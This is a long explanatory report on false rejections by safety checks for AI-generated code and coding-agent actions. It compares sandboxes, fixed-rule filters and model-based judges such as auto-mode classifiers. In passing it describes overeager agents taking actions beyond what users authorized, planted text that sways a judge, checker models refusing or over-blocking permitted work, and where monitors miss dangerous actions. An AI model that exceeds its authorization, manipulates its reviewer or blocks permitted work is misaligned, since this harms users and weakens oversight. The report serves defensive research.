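Losing 1% or 2% of items is unimportant for many purposes, but it distorts the conclusions if the rejected items differ from the rest, and they usually do. A check rejects a program because of the code it contains, and that code depends on the task. Sieve's check rejected half of the first scripts for complex Audit questions and none for simple cron questions. Retries recover the easy cases, so the items still rejected are even less like a random sample. In the previous section's example, the five queries per thousand that no rewrite could satisfy would fail every night.

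In a hypothetical example, a company scans 1,000 servers each night for signs of a break-in, and a model writes a script for each one. The 300 busiest servers compress their logs, so their scripts need Python's `gzip` module. The allowlist doesn't include `gzip`, so the check rejects all 300 scripts.

| | Servers | Actual break-ins | Scripts that run | Break-ins found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers | 700 | 14 | 700 | 14 |
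| Busy servers | 300 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 44 | 700 | 14 |

The pipeline found break-ins on 14 of the 700 servers it scanned, or 2%, but the true rate across all servers is 4.4%. Every script that ran gave the right answer, so an accuracy test on the completed scans would give a perfect score.

The size of the error has a simple formula. Let *a* be an item's chance of passing the check and *m* the true value the pipeline would have measured for it. Then

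average among survivors − true average = Cov(*a*, *m*) ÷ average of *a*

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if items with high values pass more often and negative if they pass less often. In the example the covariance is −0.0168 and the average chance of passing is 0.7, which gives −0.024, the gap between 4.4% and 2%. If the check had rejected 30% of scripts at random, the covariance would be zero. The company would have fewer results, but its estimate would still be right on average.

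Statistical adjustment can't correct the estimate afterward, because the remaining data include no busy servers from which to estimate the rest. The company knows only that between 14 and 314 of its servers have had a break-in. Running a few dozen of the rejected scripts by hand in an isolated environment would narrow that range quickly, and reading even one of them would reveal the missing module.

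Average accuracy can hide the same problem. If Luo and colleagues had excluded the rejected Sieve queries instead of scoring them as zero, the average without retries would have been about 0.94 (0.724 ÷ 0.77), almost the same as with retries, and the check would have seemed not to reduce accuracy.

*MuninAI* reports a real case, although a safety check didn't cause it. The paper tested three models on 199 questions about scientific papers. In one setup, each model received the five documents that best matched the question and had to answer in a single step. gpt-oss-20b got 80% of the questions it attempted right, compared with 50% and 42% for the two Qwen models, but it ended without a final message on 162 of the 199. It got only 10.1% of all the questions right, while the others got 12.6% and 21.1%, so counting only attempted answers would have ranked the worst model first. The paper counts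 missing answers as wrong and reports how many there were, and a pipeline can do the same for rejections.

### What should the pipeline record?

A log that records only success or failure can't show any of these problems. It should at least distinguish the following outcomes, since each needs a different response.

| Outcome | Did the code run? | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | No | The rule that matched, and whether the program was harmless |
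| No verdict | No | The check itself, which may have crashed or timed out |
| Runtime error | Partly | The program and its data |
| Timeout | Partly | The time limit and the size of the input |
| Wrong answer | Yes | The program's logic |

A pipeline can record the first four automatically. Wrong answers are harder to record because the program appears to have succeeded. Including some questions with known answers in every batch can help estimate how common they are.

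The part of *MuninAI* that reads papers makes a similar distinction. When it can't answer a question, it reports whether the paper lacked the answer, couldn't be parsed, matched an ambiguous reference, was outside the selected collection, or wasn't available. Only the first is a finding about the paper. The others are faults that a user or operator can fix, and a single "not found" would hide them. The evaluation covers the agents' traces as well as their final answers, so it can report why the system withheld an answer.

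MuninAI also labels the code it returns as executed, compiled or linted. It executes Python in a sandbox, compiles C++ without running it, and only parses and lints R (linting is an automatic search for likely mistakes). Without the label, a user might assume that an R script was tested as thoroughly as a Python one. The difference matters especially for charts, since a script that plots the wrong column can pass linting.

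The log should record the exact rule behind each rejection or denial and the code that triggered it. In October 2026, Anthropic added the classifier's verdict to the records Claude Code can export for monitoring, so that operators can tell the classifier's decisions from those of fixed permission rules. An optional field names the built-in rule behind a block. Operators can also attach their own script, called a hook, to capture the exact input of each denied call. With these records, an operator could see that the three denials at the end of a run all came from attempts to reach the same storage bucket.

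Claude Code's list of recent denials can omit some refusals. For example, if the classifier's response is unreadable, Claude Code denies the call but doesn't add it to the list. An operator who counts the entries will underestimate how many calls didn't run.

The records can also stop without warning. On October 21, Anthropic introduced an event for every tool call that a rule, the classifier, a hook or the sandbox stopped, sent back or put to the user. Six days later, Claude Code stopped sending it. A dashboard built on that event would have shown refusals falling to zero, which could be mistaken for an improvement. Logging the number of actions checked as well as the number refused makes this easier to catch, because a working check should still produce thousands of approvals.

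The final output should keep a place for each missing item. In the server example, the table should include the 300 missing rows, marked "not scanned: `gzip` not permitted", along with the other 700. This matters even more if another model will summarize the table. MuninAI stores an explicit null when it can't obtain a paper's authors, because a model tends to read an absent field as "not applicable" and a null as "unknown".

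The operator should compare rejection rates for each type of task, because the total can look normal even when the check rejects every program of one type. Suppose a pipeline runs 1,000 programs a night and the check normally rejects 2% of them. That is 20 rejections, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so an alarm set at three standard deviations above the average would go off at 34. One night, an update to the check makes it reject all 12 programs that draw charts. The total rises to about 32, so the alarm does not go off. A count by task type would show that all 12 chart programs were rejected.

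## Can confinement by the operating system replace rejection?

Confinement can often replace rejection for file writes and subprocess calls. The operating system doesn't predict what the program will do. It runs the program but restricts its writes to a disposable folder and applies the same limits to any process the program starts. This lets many programs finish that a static check would wrongly reject. Confinement also produces errors, and it doesn't protect files that the program has permission to change.

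Confinement works because a program can't write a file without making a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. When the program makes the call, the path is definite, even if the program built it from variables, and code that never runs makes no calls. The kernel can therefore allow or deny each request without solving the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable. A denial blocks only that operation, and the program usually gets an error that it may be able to handle.

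### What each layer does

Designers often combine several of these layers.

| Layer | A file write | A new process |
|---|---|---|
| User permissions and read-only folders | Succeeds only in writable folders | Runs as the same user, with the same folders |
| System-call filter | Usually passes, and the folder rules decide | Inherits the filter, which can also refuse new processes |
| Emulated kernel | Goes to the emulated kernel, not the host's | Exists only inside the emulated kernel |
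| Small virtual machine | Changes a virtual disk | Runs on the virtual machine's own kernel |

*Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a sandbox, Judge, that runs solutions to programming problems. Judge drops administrator rights before it starts a solution, and makes the whole file system read-only except for the working directory. A solution gains no extra write access by starting another program, because that program can write only to the same directory.

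A system-call filter restricts which requests a program may make to the kernel. Docker, which runs programs in containers (isolated groups of processes that share the host's kernel), by default blocks about 44 of more than 300 calls. Such a filter is a poor way to control where a program writes, because nearly every program has to open files and the filter receives only the memory address of the path, not the path itself. It is more useful for controlling the creation of processes. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a sandbox that combines folder rules with a filter and counts new processes so that it can refuse any beyond a set number.

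An emulated kernel puts a second kernel between the program and the real one. OpenAI's 2021 Codex sandbox used gVisor for this. The security design for healthcare AI agents in *Caging the Agents* (2026) also uses gVisor, to keep harmful commands from reaching other containers or the host. A small virtual machine isolates the program further by running its own complete kernel on simulated hardware. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation but the most work to set up.

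### The chart script under both systems

An earlier example drew a bar chart of failed logins and ended with this line:

```
plt.savefig("failures.png")
```

A static check that bans file writes rejects an entire script for calling `savefig`. No rewrite can both pass the check and save a chart, so at best the analyst gets the numbers as text.

Under confinement, the system creates an empty scratch folder, makes it the script's working directory, and leaves everything else read-only. As Matplotlib loads, it tries to save its list of fonts in the user's home folder, and the kernel denies the write. Matplotlib prints a warning and uses a temporary folder instead. The script then saves `failures.png` in the scratch folder. When the script ends, the system gives the chart to the analyst and deletes the folder. The script couldn't have overwritten any chart the analyst already had with that name.

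Confinement also helps with other false rejections described earlier. The program whose deletion never happens runs normally. The scikit-learn program can start its four processes if the process limit allows it. If a script does try to delete the log, the kernel denies the deletion.

A confined program can still stop halfway, a drawback confinement shares with restricted interpreters. But if the program has written only to the scratch folder, deleting that folder removes everything it left behind.

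### Confinement has false denials too

Judge kills a program as soon as it makes a system call that isn't on an allowlist. Fu and colleagues permit 78 calls for C and C++ but 312 for Python, because Python's interpreter needs more. The Python list can't exclude much, since Docker's general-purpose filter permits roughly as many calls.

A Python program doesn't need many system calls for any one job. In *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers* (2017), Wan, Lo and colleagues tested eight popular containers, recorded which system calls each one made, and then blocked the rest. The lists of allowed calls had 66 to 105 entries, and a web framework running on Python needed only 74. The researchers didn't try this with Python alone, because a Python program could make any call. Model-written code is just as hard to predict, so its list has to be long.

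Wan and colleagues found no false denials in 30 ordinary uses of their containers, but the true rate could still be as high as about 12%. Some of the uses, such as setting and reading a value in a database, also closely matched the tests that had produced the lists.

In a larger comparison, Fu and colleagues ran existing Python solutions to 8,234 programming problems in Judge and in Firejail, a widely used sandbox. In Judge, 7,058 passed, compared with 6,851 in Firejail. So at least 207 of the programs that passed in Judge (2.9%) failed in Firejail.

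Some of the 207 may not have been false denials. Judge finished the set about 10% faster, so some programs may have run out of time in Firejail, and Fu and colleagues also mention compilation problems. The comparison also doesn't show how many correct programs Judge stopped. Another 1,176 solutions failed in Judge, perhaps because of its limits, or because they were wrong or gave valid answers that the tests didn't recognize. Running the same solutions without a sandbox would have helped to separate these causes.

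### A false denial can become a wrong label

False rejections matter more when the results train a model. In reinforcement learning for code, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a sandbox runs them against tests, and training makes the model more likely to write solutions like those that passed. If the sandbox stops a correct program, the program fails its tests and training treats it as wrong.

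A sandbox stops programs because of what they do, so wrongly stopping correct ones can teach the model to prefer some methods over others. If these errors affected every kind of program equally often, they would mostly add noise. Suppose a model can solve a problem with threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) or without them, and its solutions are correct 90% of the time with threads and 70% without. If the sandbox kills a third of the correct threaded solutions, only 60% of threaded solutions pass, and training favors the less accurate method.

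A developer can reduce this problem by recording why each program ended and excluding from training any that the sandbox stopped, but training would then no longer discourage forbidden operations. Fu and colleagues didn't have the resources to test Judge in reinforcement learning, so it isn't known how much its higher pass rate would improve a trained model.

### Filters go out of date

A system-call filter can also start blocking harmless programs after a software update. In the libc-alpha mailing-list discussion *Seccomp implications for glibc wrapper function changes* (2017), the programmer Michael Kerrisk reports that an update to the standard C library broke his filter for the call that opens files. The update had changed how the library makes that request, even though his own code was the same.

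Docker later had a more serious problem of this kind. A new version of the C library started processes with a call named `clone3`, and used the older `clone` if the kernel returned an error meaning that `clone3` didn't exist. But Docker's filter returned an error meaning that the operation wasn't permitted. According to the notes in openSUSE's `clone3` patch for Docker, the library treats that error as fatal, so harmless programs failed. Docker's developers fixed this by changing which error the filter returned, after what one user on GitHub described as a couple of months of problems.

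The program `tar`, which unpacks archives, failed for a similar reason. A bug report on GitHub traces the failure to a new call for changing file permissions, which the filter didn't recognize. In both cases the program could have done its work another way but received the wrong error. Judge's policy is even stricter, because it kills a program at the first forbidden call, before the program can try an alternative.

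### Combining code analysis with confinement

Researchers at Brown University propose using code analysis to find out what a program might do and sandboxes to control how it does it. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the tools that an agent calls. Other developers usually write these tools and may describe them incompletely. For example, a tool might write a file, as described, but also report its usage over the network.

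Code analysis first lists every kind of effect the tool could have, such as writing a file or sending data. When the agent calls the tool, a policy engine compares this list with the policy for the current request. If the policy forbids all network use and the tool might use the network, the engine blocks the call.

The analysis alone can't enforce a policy such as "write only in the workspace", because it can't determine the path in advance. The developer therefore wraps each file write in a small sandbox, which receives the policy along with the call and checks the actual path. A second analysis confirms that every write goes through one of these sandboxes and that the tool can't change the policy. For shell commands, whose contents the analysis can't examine, the prototype makes all file writes temporary and checks them when the subprocess ends.

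The researchers tested this on three scenarios, each with a version the user intended and a version with an unwanted effect.

| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Analysis and small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fixed sandbox and the analysis both made a false denial in the scenario where a user asked an agent to save a file in the project folder and add instructions to `.bashrc`, which the shell reads when it starts. The fixed sandbox always protects `.bashrc`. The analysis alone couldn't determine which files the tool would write, so the policy engine blocked all writes.

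Six cases are too few to estimate an error rate. The researchers also supplied the correct policy for every request, so the test shows that the prototype can enforce a precise policy, but not that a system could work out the policy by itself. The approach also requires developers to modify their tools, and the prototype handles only tools written in Rust. Adam and colleagues expect more false denials with Python and JavaScript, which are harder to analyze.

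### Scratch folders in working systems

A simpler compromise is to keep a static check but allow writes to one folder. *SPEAR* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a LinkedIn system in which an agent improves another model's prompts. The agent tests a prompt on labeled examples, writes Python to look for patterns in the mistakes, and revises the prompt.

SPEAR's check permits eight modules, including pandas, and blocks network access and shell commands. The code can read the test results but not change them. It can write only to a scratch directory created for that run, where the agent keeps notes between steps. Each program gets 60 seconds and 512 MB of memory. SPEAR's designers assume that the model and data are trustworthy, describe the process isolation as "advisory", and recommend a machine without network access for sensitive data. They don't report how often the check rejects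 a program.

Claude Code has an optional sandbox that relies on the operating system. According to Anthropic, shell commands in this sandbox can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and the same limits apply to every process they start. Claude Code also gives programs the temporary folder's path, which prevents false denials for the many tools that need one. If a tool must write elsewhere, the user can add that folder with the `allowWrite` setting.

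Some harmless tools still fail. Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox, and neither does `watchman`, which monitors files for changes. Most database clients can't connect even to a permitted server, because they don't use the sandbox's network proxy. Git can fail to switch branches if it has to replace a protected file. Users can exempt a command from the sandbox, but it then runs with the user's full access, so Anthropic recommends `allowWrite` when a tool only needs to write to another folder.

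After a failure, the agent may also ask to rerun the command outside the sandbox. Depending on the mode, the user or a classifier decides, or Claude Code automatically denies or grants the request. An approved retry recovers work that a false denial would have stopped, but it gives the command full access even if it only needed to write one more file. For an unattended job, it seems safer to switch these retries off and list the necessary folders in advance. The operator should also set Claude Code to exit if the sandbox can't start, because by default it runs commands without one.

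Some coding agents lack such a sandbox. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven systems' source code, finds that OpenAI's Codex agent has the most substantial sandbox, while OpenCode relies on permission rules alone.

### Start-up time

Confinement adds a delay to every run, including runs that would have done no harm. Wang and Zheng list approximate start-up times for several methods:

| Method | Start-up time |
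|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms |
| Firejail or bubblewrap (folder rules and a filter) | 30 ms |
| Firecracker (a small virtual machine) | 100 ms |
| gVisor | 200 ms |
| Docker without administrator rights | 300 ms |

Sandlock is their own system, and the times will differ on other machines. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, reports a start-up time of under 200 ms for one commercial service that uses Firecracker.

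An agent that runs 30 short commands a minute would spend nine seconds per minute starting Docker containers, compared with about 0.2 seconds for Sandlock. For a system like Sieve, which runs one script per question, the delay hardly matters. A false rejection that leads to another model call could add about a minute, as much time as starting 200 containers.

Loading software can take much longer than isolating it. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a container with three large Python packages took 17.4 seconds to be ready when the machine hadn't stored the packages. Downloading and unpacking them took 15 of those seconds. With the packages already on disk and compiled, importing one took 1 to 2.8 seconds. Restoring a saved copy of memory with the package already loaded took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

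Confinement can also slow code after start-up. *Caging the Agents* reports that gVisor makes reading a file from start to finish roughly 20% to 40% slower. This made little difference to the paper's agents, which spend most of their time waiting for a model, but it could matter for scripts that search very large logs.

### Damage inside the permitted folder

A sandbox can't protect a folder that it lets the program change. This matters little for an empty scratch folder, which mainly needs a size limit (Judge allows 64 MB per file). But a coding agent has to edit the user's real project, and a mistake could overwrite a day's work without breaking any sandbox rule. Anthropic's guide to choosing a sandbox gives the same warning about any method that makes the project folder writable.

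Sandlock can undo such mistakes. It can hold a program's file changes separately until the run ends, then apply them, discard them, or keep them for inspection. A safety check could then examine what the program actually changed. For the earlier request to split a log by day, the check might find 31 new files, with existing files unchanged, and apply the changes. If the original log was missing, it could discard them all.

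This covers only changes to files, so it can't recall a message the program has sent or undo an update to a database on another machine. The check also has to take the user's request into account, because deleting the original log would be correct if the user had asked for it.

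## Do checks that read the task make fewer false rejections?

They can, but it depends on what other information the check has. A check that reads the task gives a second language model the user's request and the proposed action, and the model decides whether the request justifies the action. In one study, such a check disrupted almost no harmless work. In another, similar checks blocked up to 37% of the actions the user had authorized, but most of those errors disappeared once the request stated what the agent was allowed to act on.

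The argument for reading the task is that the same write can be necessary for one request and harmful for another. Joos and Pradel give the example of `.bashrc`, the shell's startup file. An agent adding a folder to the shell's search path needs to write a line to it. An agent updating a README has no reason to touch it, and a bad line there would run every time the user opened a shell. A fixed rule for `.bashrc` will be wrong in one of these cases. Adam and colleagues' prototype, described in the previous section, handled a similar case because the researchers supplied the right policy for each request, which a check that reads the task has to work out itself.

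### How AgentBouncer decides

AgentBouncer, Joos and Pradel's defense for coding agents, pauses the system calls that an agent's tools make and decides whether to allow each one. One software task involves about 28,000 of these decisions. Joos and Pradel estimate that asking a model about every one would take 25 hours and cost $13 per task, so AgentBouncer uses two cheaper methods for nearly all of them.

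One is a list of 60 fixed rules that all grant permission, such as to run standard system programs or read shared libraries. These rules settle 96.7% of the decisions. The other is a cache that reuses the model's earlier decisions from the same run. When the model allows access to a file, it can extend that permission to the whole folder, which helps when a test writes dozens of temporary files. The cache settles another 3.3%, leaving the model an average of 7.8 decisions per task.

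For each of those, the model receives the user's task, the agent's command, the agent's stated reason for running it, and the operation itself. It judges whether the task needs the operation and whether the operation is safe. It denies anything unsafe, however necessary it seems, and allows anything that is clearly safe and necessary. When the need is less clear, the model must be more certain that the operation is safe. It therefore lets an agent write a scratch file to a temporary folder even if the file's purpose isn't obvious yet, which suits agents that explore before settling on a solution.

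### False denials and failed calls

Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer and several alternatives on 85 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with tests that show whether a fix works. The table covers the runs without an attack.

| Protection | Tasks solved | Harmless calls that met a denial | Harmless calls that failed because of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.47% | None | None |
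| AgentBouncer | 72.94% | 3.42% | 0.25% |
| AgentSentinel | 76.47% | 2.48% | 2.48% |
| Drift | 67.06% | 1.04% | 1.04% |
| AgentSpec | 63.53% | 25.87% | 25.87% |
| AgentBouncer's fixed rules alone | 8.24% | 45.71% | 13.91% |
| Llama Guard on each call | 1.18% | 71.57% | 71.57% |

AgentSpec uses fixed rules. The others all use language models, except for AgentBouncer's rules when run alone. AgentSentinel reviews events just after they happen and kills the process if one looks unsafe. Drift writes a plan for the task and checks each call against it. Llama Guard, a general safety classifier from Meta, reads the task and the proposed call, but it refused most harmless calls. Reading the task isn't enough to prevent false rejections if the model judges shell commands poorly.

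In the table, a call meets a denial if AgentBouncer refuses at least one of its operations. The call fails only if the check then causes it to return an error or time out. Fewer than one in ten of the harmless calls that met a denial failed.

For example, the command `ls`, which lists files, often opens `/etc/passwd` to convert numeric user IDs into names. If AgentBouncer denies that request, `ls` gets a permission error, prints the numbers instead, and still lists every file. AgentBouncer also appends a note about any denials to the tool's output, so the agent can tell them from ordinary bugs. In the runs with attacks, requests to open `/etc/passwd` caused 79% of the false denials. The judge's prompt lists that file as sensitive, so these errors came from the instructions more than from the model's judgment.

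AgentSentinel made fewer false denials than AgentBouncer, but it kills the whole process, so it had about ten times as many failed calls. The agent usually recovered by trying again, and solved 76% of the tasks.

That success rate is higher than with no protection, probably by chance. With 85 tasks, the 95% margin of error on a success rate near 72% is about 10 percentage points either way, so AgentBouncer could have reduced success by several points without a detectable difference in this test. AgentSpec's drop to 63.53% is also within that margin, but the 340 runs with attacks are further evidence that it reduces success. In those runs, the agent completed its legitimate task 59% of the time under AgentSpec and 74% without protection.

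The false denial rate also varies with the model. When Joos and Pradel used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as both agent and judge, only 0.35% of harmless calls were denied.

### How good were the fixed rules?

One of AgentSpec's rules blocks any command that runs Python. This is a poor rule for a coding agent, which needs Python to run tests, and as a result the agent submitted mostly untested code. The rule comes from a set written for agents whose main tool is a Python interpreter. Joos and Pradel translated that set for an agent that uses the shell.

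AgentBouncer's 60 rules were also meant to work with a model. Without the model, the system denied everything the rules didn't cover, including any write to the repository, so the agent couldn't save a fix. The agent still solved seven of the 85 tasks because it could submit a patch without changing the files. The rules alone stopped every attack in the test, while the full system let 10.59% succeed.

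Adding a rule that allows writes in the project folder would probably have recovered much of the lost success. Joos and Pradel didn't test such a setup, which would resemble the operating-system sandboxes in the previous section. Their results show that a model can outperform two sets of badly fitting rules, but they don't show how much a model would add to a sandbox with sensible permissions. Joos and Pradel also accept that fixed rules may be enough when the tasks follow a known pattern. Sieve's log searches, which read one file and print an answer, seem to fit that description.

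### Claude Code's two stages

Claude Code's auto mode checks whole tool calls instead of single operations. By November 2026, interactive sessions started in this mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

In Anthropic's first description of the design, file reads and searches run without review. Edits inside the project folder also skip review, since the user can inspect them through version control. Other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier unless the user has already allowed them with a narrow rule.

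The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes-or-no verdict without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the call, the call runs. Otherwise, a second stage reasons through the same information and makes the final decision.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
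| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The reasoning stage sees only calls that the quick stage has flagged, so it can reverse a block but can't add one. It can reduce false denials, but it can't reduce misses and may add to them. The 52 dangerous actions came from overeager agents, not attacks.

Anthropic made these measurements itself, using calls from its employees. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true miss rate could be from roughly 8% to 30%. Anthropic doesn't state how many of the 10,000 calls were reads or edits that skip the classifier. If many were, the false denial rate for shell commands is higher than 0.4%.

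Anthropic also tried a version of the classifier that was given the agent's calls but not the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. This comparison is direct evidence that reading the request prevents false denials, because the main difference between the versions was whether the classifier was given the user's messages. The company gives no figures for it.

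Reading the request can also make the classifier miss dangerous actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as approval. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Anthropic reports that changes of this kind reduced the miss rate from 12% to 7% in tests with synthetic attacks, but it doesn't report how they affected the false denial rate.

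### Why an outside test found 19.8%

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests for routine maintenance: canceling jobs, restarting services, and deleting old files or branches. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many targets they covered, and how risky the setting was. A typical request asked the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system with several similar jobs. The researchers decided in advance which targets each request covered.

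The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode blocked 22 of the 111 that stayed within the limits (19.8%) and allowed 115 of the 142 that went beyond them.

The false denial rate is about 50 times Anthropic's 0.4%, mainly because the requests were much harder. Most calls in an ordinary coding session are routine, such as running the tests. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side and left the limits vague. The two figures can both be right. If 2% of ordinary harmless calls were as difficult as these and the rest never met a false denial, the overall rate would be

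0.02 × 19.8% ≈ 0.4%

Ji and colleagues also describe their results as a stress test, not as a contradiction of Anthropic's figures.

The error rate also depends on how actions are counted. Of the 111 harmless actions, 42 were file edits that the classifier doesn't review. Without them, the classifier blocked 22 of 69, or 31.9%. But the agent sometimes retried blocked commands, and each retry counted as another error. This happened especially with service restarts, which account for 13 of the 22 errors.

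Auto mode also blocked far more harmless actions in high-risk settings, such as services that real customers use, than in low-risk ones (34.8% versus 9.2%). It seems to have responded partly to how dangerous an action looked, even when the user had authorized it.

The false denials didn't reduce overall success. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, a difference of four tasks.

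### Requests that leave out the limits

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of three coding agents. The checkers blocked 37% of authorized actions in Claude Code, 10% in OpenAI's Codex and 31% in Qwen Code. No checker blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than authorized ones.

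The checkers often lacked the information they needed. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared in neither the request nor the output of the agent's tools. For instance, a request might ask the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets when the benchmark's answer key allowed deleting only the user's own, a limit that a person reading the request couldn't have known either.

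Yang and colleagues then added to each request a sentence stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete and in which environment. They reran the checkers on the recorded actions with and without the sentence.

| Checker | Authorized actions blocked, without → with | Forbidden actions allowed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42% → 2% | 67% → 8% |
| Codex | 10% → 3% | 92% → 20–26% |
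| Qwen Code | 29% → 2% | 80% → 20% |

One sentence reduced both kinds of error, which adjusting a checker's strictness usually can't do. The evidence is weakest for Codex's false denials, where the change was just short of statistical significance. The sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users will forget some limits and get others wrong, and the study didn't test that.

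The agents also did better when they redid the tasks with the extra sentence. They proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs, and Claude Code reached the correct final result in 94% of its runs, compared with 25% before. Asking the user about the limits at the start might therefore prevent more trouble than a better checker.

A clearer policy can reduce false rejections even if the check doesn't read the request. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested models that compare an agent's action with 23 written rules. When each rule was a single sentence, the model Jev 1.14 flagged 30.6% of 252 harmless actions. Adding examples of what each rule did and didn't cover reduced this to 4.8%, and the model also recognized more of the hazards. The actions were synthetic, and Beno works for Agent Approve, which is building a product of this kind.

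Precise wording matters more when there are many rules. If each of 23 rules independently matched 1% of harmless actions by mistake, about 21% of harmless actions would set off at least one false alarm.

### Commands with hidden effects

A judge that reads only the request and the command can't determine what the command will do, even if the request is precise. For example, `make clean` normally deletes files that a build has produced, but in a badly written project it could delete the source code too.

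*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, which runs the command before judging it. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command with the network off, and records which files changed and what the command tried to contact. A model then compares this record with the user's task. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves; otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. The previous section suggested using Sandlock in a similar way.

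The researchers built 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and command, but in one the command ran a harmless tool, and in the other the tool also destroyed a file. The table shows how often the judge blocked the harmless version.

| What the judge saw | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|
| The command alone | 52.0% |
| The full conversation, including the request | 61.8% |
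| The conversation and a model's prediction of the effects | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the observed effects | 1.0% |

In this test, judges made more false denials when given the conversation and almost none when given the effects. A judge given the effects and the command, but not the request, blocked none of the harmless tasks. The request added little because the harm was always the loss of a file that the project needed, which is easy to recognize in a list of changes. Judging the `.bashrc` example would require both the request and the effects, since the same added line is right for one request and wrong for the other.

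The 1.0% is one task in 102, so the true rate could be as high as 5.3%. Other systems that never saw the effects also blocked few harmless tasks, but they missed most of the harm. For example, Claude Code's auto mode blocked only 3.9% of harmless tasks, but 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in damage.

Like Sandlock, Caper can't undo effects on other machines, so it would be hard to use for a task that has to update a remote database.

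### Judges that fail or change their minds

A reviewing model can block an action without judging it. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that many blocks in their tests came from failed reviews, not correct denials. Repairing the format of the model's output produced usable decisions but also changed which authorized requests went through. Adding a second reviewer removed some errors but caused new refusals of valid requests.

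A more capable checker can also make more false rejections. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's usual checker model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, the new model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage. Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block, so false rejections on a set of 224 authorized actions rose from 23 to 134. An operator who saw only the number of blocks might have thought the new model was more careful.

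A model's verdicts can also vary from run to run, unlike a static check's. Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's usual checker judge the same 24 forbidden actions three times, and it wrongly allowed 13, 10 and 16 of them. A developer who uses a model as a judge therefore needs to repeat each test to learn the model's error rate. AgentBouncer's cache keeps verdicts consistent within a run, but it also preserves mistakes, so a falsely denied operation can't succeed until the next run.

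An attacker may be able to influence what the judge reads. Joos and Pradel's judge receives the task and the agent's stated reasons, but no tool output. Attacks that planted text in the task succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 7% for other attacks. Anthropic withholds both tool output and the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something.

But withholding information from a checker can cause false denials. A command to cancel a job may contain only an ID number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier command. Yang and colleagues found in a separate comparison that giving a range of models the tool outputs and the current details of each target reduced false denials from 25% to 16%. Claude Code's checker doesn't receive those outputs. Of the eight false denials it still made after the researchers stated the limits, four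 involved canceling a job by its ID.

### Time and cost

AgentBouncer increased the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds and the cost by $0.0036, or 38%. The model takes about 3.3 seconds per decision, so its 7.8 decisions per task take up about 26 of the extra seconds. Intercepting thousands of system calls presumably accounts for much of the rest. AgentSentinel, which makes about 64 model calls per task, added 4.5 times as much delay.

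Caper's judge takes a median of 3.2 seconds per command, and its sandbox adds about half a second when it allows the command. Specialized models can be much faster. In Beno's tests, Jev 1.14 took a median of 120 milliseconds to check an action against all the rules and cost $0.46 per thousand requests.

For a system like Sieve, even a slow judge could save time. Sieve's model takes a median of 63 seconds per query, so a judge that added 3.3 seconds to every script would make up for the delay if it prevented an extra attempt for about one script in 19. Sieve's static check rejected 23% of first scripts with Gemini, so preventing that many extra attempts seems achievable. With GPT-5.4 it rejected none, so the judge would only add delay.

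A developer could avoid most of that delay by keeping the static check and sending only the rejected scripts to the judge, much as Claude Code's reasoning stage reviews only flagged calls. The judge would sometimes reverse a correct rejection, so the sandbox would still have to contain the scripts the judge let through.

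## How strict should a check be?

A check is too strict when its false rejections do more harm than the check prevents. Whether this happens depends on how accurate the check is and what share of the programs it screens are harmful. That share is easy to misjudge because harmful programs are usually far more common in test sets than in real traffic.

### Ten harmful programs in 10,000

Suppose a model writes 10,000 programs and 10 of them are harmful. The check catches all 10 and rejects 1.8% of the other 9,990. These detection and false-rejection rates are close to what Shinde and colleagues measured for STELP. The check makes 10 correct rejections and about 180 false ones, so about 95% of its rejections are mistakes.

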